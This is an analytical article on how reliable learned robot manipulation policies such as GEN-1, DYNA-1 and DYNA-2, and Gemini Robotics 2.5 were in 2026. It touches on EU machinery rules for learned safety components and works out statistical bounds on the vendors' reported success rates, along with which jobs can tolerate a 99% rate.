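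For a robot that must balance to stay upright, the safe response may be to crouch or sit down, which takes working motors, power and balance software. If a learned policy does the balancing, the safety function depends on the policy it was supposed to make less critical. The simplest alternative is to keep people farther away than the robot can fall, which rules out much of the work that humanoids are meant to do.

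### Learned safety components in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need an independent assessment, one of which is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

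A separation monitor with fixed rules falls outside that category, but a learned failure detector might fall inside it if a manufacturer relies on it to protect people. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". It is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that stops learning before it goes on sale, as most do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, also changed the rules for AI in machinery. It amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery products. Instead, the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French occupational-safety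 body, says that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission adds those requirements, manufacturers may rely on relevant standards adopted under the AI Act.

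## How reliable are the best learned policies in late 2026?

The highest success rates that companies published for learned manipulation policies in 2026 range from 96% to 99.9%, all on short, repetitive tasks. The newest success rate in unfamiliar homes is 56%. Most of these numbers come from the companies that make the policies, which often don't report the trial counts needed to calculate a confidence bound. Openly available policies are much less reliable, at least on the PhAIL benchmark, where the best of four averaged 4.0 minutes between failures or assists.

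### GEN-1's unbroken runs

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, which it believes is the first general-purpose model to master simple physical tasks. Generalist first trained the model without robot data, on over half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices during everyday activities. It then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data.

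The last column of this table gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate, based on the runs that Generalist shows on video. After $n$ successes in a row, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Task | Success rate of the older GEN-0 | Success rate of GEN-1 | GEN-1's run without intervention | Lower bound from the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing phones | 62% | 99% | 100 | 97.0% |
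| Folding boxes | 81% | 99% | 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 50% | 99% | 200 | 98.5% |
| Folding T-shirts | not given | not given | 86 | 96.6% |
| Packing blocks | not given | not given | 1,800 | 99.8% |
| Kitting car parts | not given | not given | over an hour | no item count |

Generalist's headline claim is that GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate on tasks where earlier models averaged 64%. The first three GEN-0 success rates in the table average 64.3%, so the claim probably covers only those three tasks.

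Generalist doesn't give the number of trials behind the 99%. If GEN-1 failed once in 100 trials, its true success rate could be as low as 95.3%. If it failed 10 times in 1,000, the rate could be as low as 98.3%. The improvement over GEN-0 is much easier to establish, because about 17 trials of each policy are enough to detect a rise from 62% to 99% with 80% power.

The bounds in the table hold only if Generalist didn't select the runs for their length, and only for conditions like those in the videos. Selection could matter, because a policy that folds 98% of boxes correctly would produce 200 correct folds in a row after about 2,800 boxes on average, or roughly nine hours at GEN-1's speed of 12.1 seconds per box. But selection can exaggerate reliability only so much, since a 95% policy would need about 80 days of non-stop folding on average to produce the same run. The run of 1,800 blocks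 is strong evidence even if Generalist did select it, because a 99.5% policy would have to pack 1.7 million blocks on average before it produced a run that long.

More seriously, some items in these runs may have been failures. "Without intervention" means only that nobody had to help, and a robot can put a badly folded box on the pile without help. A policy with a true success rate of 99% has only a 13% chance of succeeding in 200 trials in a row, yet Generalist shows two such runs. The true rates may be a little above 99%, the runs may come from longer sessions, or they may include a few badly folded boxes. If they do include failures, the bounds support only a weaker claim, about the share of items that needed no human help.

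For the kitting task, in which the robot collects a set of car parts, only the running time is available, so the success rate per part can't be estimated. The robot ran for one hour without an intervention, which supports a mean time between interventions of at least 20 minutes at 95% confidence.

Generalist also selected which tasks to report. It acknowledges that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%, but doesn't say how many or which ones, so a buyer can't use the average to predict how GEN-1 would do on a new task. By comparison, the phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials. Those trials put the lower bound on its success rate at only 94.8%, but readers know what the researchers counted and on which machines.

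### Five bad napkins and 200,000 towels

The best-known endurance test of a learned policy is that of DYNA-1, which Dyna Robotics (2025) announced in April 2025. The policy had folded napkins with two fixed arms for over 24 hours without human intervention. In *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, Pierce (2025) describes how the robot takes a cloth napkin from a stack, folds it four times and puts it in a bin. During the test, the policy folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%.

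That is about five failures, none of which stopped the robot. With five failures in 850 trials, the true success rate is at least 98.8% at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the count as more than 700 napkins, which would lower the bound only to 98.7%. A single 24-hour run without an intervention supports a mean of at least eight hours between interventions. A fault that stops the robot once a week on average would have an 87% chance of not appearing in such a run.

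Dyna's speed figure, 60% of human speed, is harder to interpret. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, so the figure implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for four folds.

Dyna has since put its robots to work in hotels and laundries, where, according to heise online, they run for up to 16 hours a day. Rivière and Denain report that in one laundry deployment, Dyna's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. This is far more evidence than any laboratory test provides, and with so many towels, chance error hardly matters. How to interpret the 99% rate depends on who inspected the towels, how strictly, and whether all ten clients had similar results. About 2,000 towels failed inspection, and if most of them belonged to one client, that client's acceptance rate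 was much lower than 99%.

The company's newest results show how much measured reliability depends on the criterion for success. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a successor to DYNA-1 trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. In real-world evaluations, both models had a task success rate of 99.9%, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1's. Since DYNA-2's pass rate can't be above 100%, DYNA-1's was at most 65%. If both rates cover the same attempts, at least a third of DYNA-1's attempts counted as task successes but failed the quality standard.

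The difference was larger at a customer's site where neither model had received any extra training. There, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed on quality, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. Dyna doesn't state how many items it counted, so readers can't calculate a bound for any of these rates. At the reported rates, a customer with 1,000 items would expect about 130 rejects from DYNA-2 and 540 from DYNA-1. Kress-Gazit and colleagues drew the same distinction between completing a task and doing it well, using the example of a robot that poured the ice and then tipped the cup over. In Dyna's case, the looser criterion gives the more marketable number. The distinction also casts some doubt on the 99.4% from the napkin run, since some of the napkins that the robot folded and binned may not have been good enough for a restaurant to use.

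### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The most prominent recent result from a working factory is Google DeepMind's. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces the company's most capable VLA so far, which it released to robotics partners in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in factory tests with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2 humanoid. On production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, the robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and five-fingered hands, so the 96% is a result for the whole system.

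The project is a proof of concept. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials matters because it affects how precisely the success rate is known. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials (96%), its true success rate could be as low as 82.4% at 95% confidence. If it succeeded in 480 of 500 (also 96%), the true rate could be as low as 94.2%.

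It is also unclear whether each trial was one bracket or a whole container. If a container holds ten brackets, a 96% success rate per bracket means the robot fills only about two-thirds of containers without a mistake ($0.96^{10}$), whereas 96% per container means it handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying bows and transferring liquids with a pipette. It reported that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, and a policy that goes from 40% to 52% has gained 30%. For a few tasks, another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives the rates themselves:

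| Laboratory task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

One new model made two of the three tasks possible, which is fast progress. But a policy that sorts brackets correctly 96% of the time still fails to fill a dustpan about half the time, and no one could have predicted that from the factory result.

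### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in September 2026 that its Helix 2.5 policy succeeded 56% of the time in 30 unfamiliar homes. This is the lowest of the headline results and in some ways the most informative, because it measures how well the policy works in new places.

In a test like this, the number of homes limits the precision more than the number of trials does. Suppose the success rate varies across homes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Even with unlimited trials in each home, the average over 30 homes would have a typical error of about 4.6 points, so the success rate across all similar homes could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 65%.

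Other household results fall well short of 99%. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's success rate at 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% for harder items such as jeans. In February 2026 they assessed six household tasks and rated only laundry folding and bedroom tidying "validated in lab", meaning that robots had shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability. Robots had significant limits even in the laboratory when watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish, and cooking was at an early research stage.

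Rivière and Denain also found good evidence of transfer to new places for only two household tasks, laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for example, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Transfer matters more in homes than in factories, because a factory can keep its surroundings fixed. People buy new pans and rearrange the furniture, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time. Rivière and Denain note that a robot that can work in a new kitchen still may not cope with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food, which nobody had tested.

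### Warehouses and workshops

The industrial side of their survey shows a similarly wide range. These rates are from early 2026 or before, and newer policies may do better on the harder tasks:

| Task | Reported success rate | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items and unloading boxes in warehouses | over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Interviews with roboticists |
| Inserting connectors into battery packs | 99% | Claim by the manufacturer, CATL |
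| Sorting packages on a conveyor | 95% | One-hour uncut video from Figure |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | Laboratory result from ByteDance |
| Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics", which included unlocking a door with a key | about 52% on average | Company demonstrations |

Warehouse picking has the best record of reliability in commercial use, but it is weak evidence about models like GEN-1. Rivière and Denain explain that the commercial tasks are simple ones that purpose-built systems already do well, and that companies can design a warehouse around the robot. The 99.9% figure also has no published count behind it, so nobody can calculate a bound.

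Speed differs too. The package-sorting humanoid was about four times slower than an average worker, and a laboratory robot that inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success took 27 seconds per connector. A high success rate at a quarter of human speed may still be worth paying for, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a success rate from a slow demonstration may not hold when the robot runs faster. Tommoro found that faster demonstrations cut the time between interventions nearly in half.

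### Is 99% enough?

Generalist calls 99% a "production-level" success rate and argues that GEN-1 makes a broad range of simple tasks commercially viable. The argument also rests on the model's speed and how little robot data it needs. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, where earlier models took about 34, and a new task needs only an hour of robot data. A factory that could never justify an engineer's time to automate a small job might be able to justify collecting that hour of data. Dyna made a similar claim for DYNA-1 in 2025, and its paying customers are the best evidence that the claim is right for at least some work. Unattended operation matters to them because, as Dyna told SiliconANGLE, many models start to make errors a few hours into a shift, and each error takes up a person's time.

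The opposing view is that the last few percent decide whether a robot is useful. 智东西 quotes a reader who commented on the Mercedes-Benz result that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line. Generalist partly agrees, acknowledging that some tasks need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 has reached. So the two sides disagree mainly about how many jobs can tolerate these failure rates.

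Box folding can tolerate a 99% success rate if failures are quick to clear. At 12.1 seconds per box, a robot folds at most about 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift, and at 99% success it spoils about 24 of them. Each spoiled box costs a few cents of cardboard. If a person can clear one away in 30 seconds, the robot needs 12 minutes of help per shift. If each failure jams the machine for five minutes, the robot needs two hours of help at the same success rate, and the case for buying it is much weaker.

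Failures cost more when a robot packs phones. Suppose that it fails to pack 1% of them and that one in 100 of those failures breaks a $500 phone. Breakages then cost an average of 5 cents for every phone the robot handles. A person earning $20 an hour who packs a phone every ten seconds costs 5.6 cents per phone, so breakages would cancel nearly all the savings on labour. To show that its robot breaks fewer than one phone in 10,000, Generalist would need to handle about 30,000 phones without breaking any, and its video shows 100.

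For other jobs, how much a failure matters depends on whether somebody can catch it in time. A bracket in the wrong container is a nuisance if a camera checks each container before it leaves the station, but a much bigger problem if a worker discovers it when the car has already arrived. If a battery pack had 20 connectors and a robot seated each correctly 99% of the time, only 82% of packs would have all 20 seated correctly. An electrical test at the same station could make that tolerable, but not if some connectors passed the test and later worked loose on the road.

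A 99% success rate therefore suits work in which failures are cheap, visible and quick to fix, such as folding towels and boxes, packing blocks, moving sturdy packages, and kitting with a check at the end. It doesn't suit long assembly jobs without checks between steps, handling fragile or expensive goods, or filling medicine orders that no barcode scanner checks afterward.

Some household tasks can tolerate occasional failures, since an owner can refold a shirt. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. By that standard, a home robot could be useful with a lower success rate than GEN-1's, though 56% is far below 90%. Cooking is less forgiving because a timing mistake can ruin the meal, and Rivière and Denain warn that the worst failures carry real risk.

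A robot's ability to improvise also makes its reliability harder to measure. GEN-1 sometimes does things that nobody trained it to do, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside or reaching for something that is falling. Generalist credits this behaviour with helping the robot recover from unexpected situations, but admits that it can also be a liability. Shaking the bag is a good idea for blocks but could break eggs, and a buyer can't tell from a success rate measured on blocks which objects the robot would treat more gently.

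Of all these results, only Dyna's laundry work involves enough items to reveal failures as rare as one in 10,000. At that rate, about 20 would have occurred among the 200,000 towels. However, the 99% acceptance rate doesn't distinguish such failures from ordinary bad folds. Folding towels is also one of the few tasks in which a robot's mistakes do little harm.
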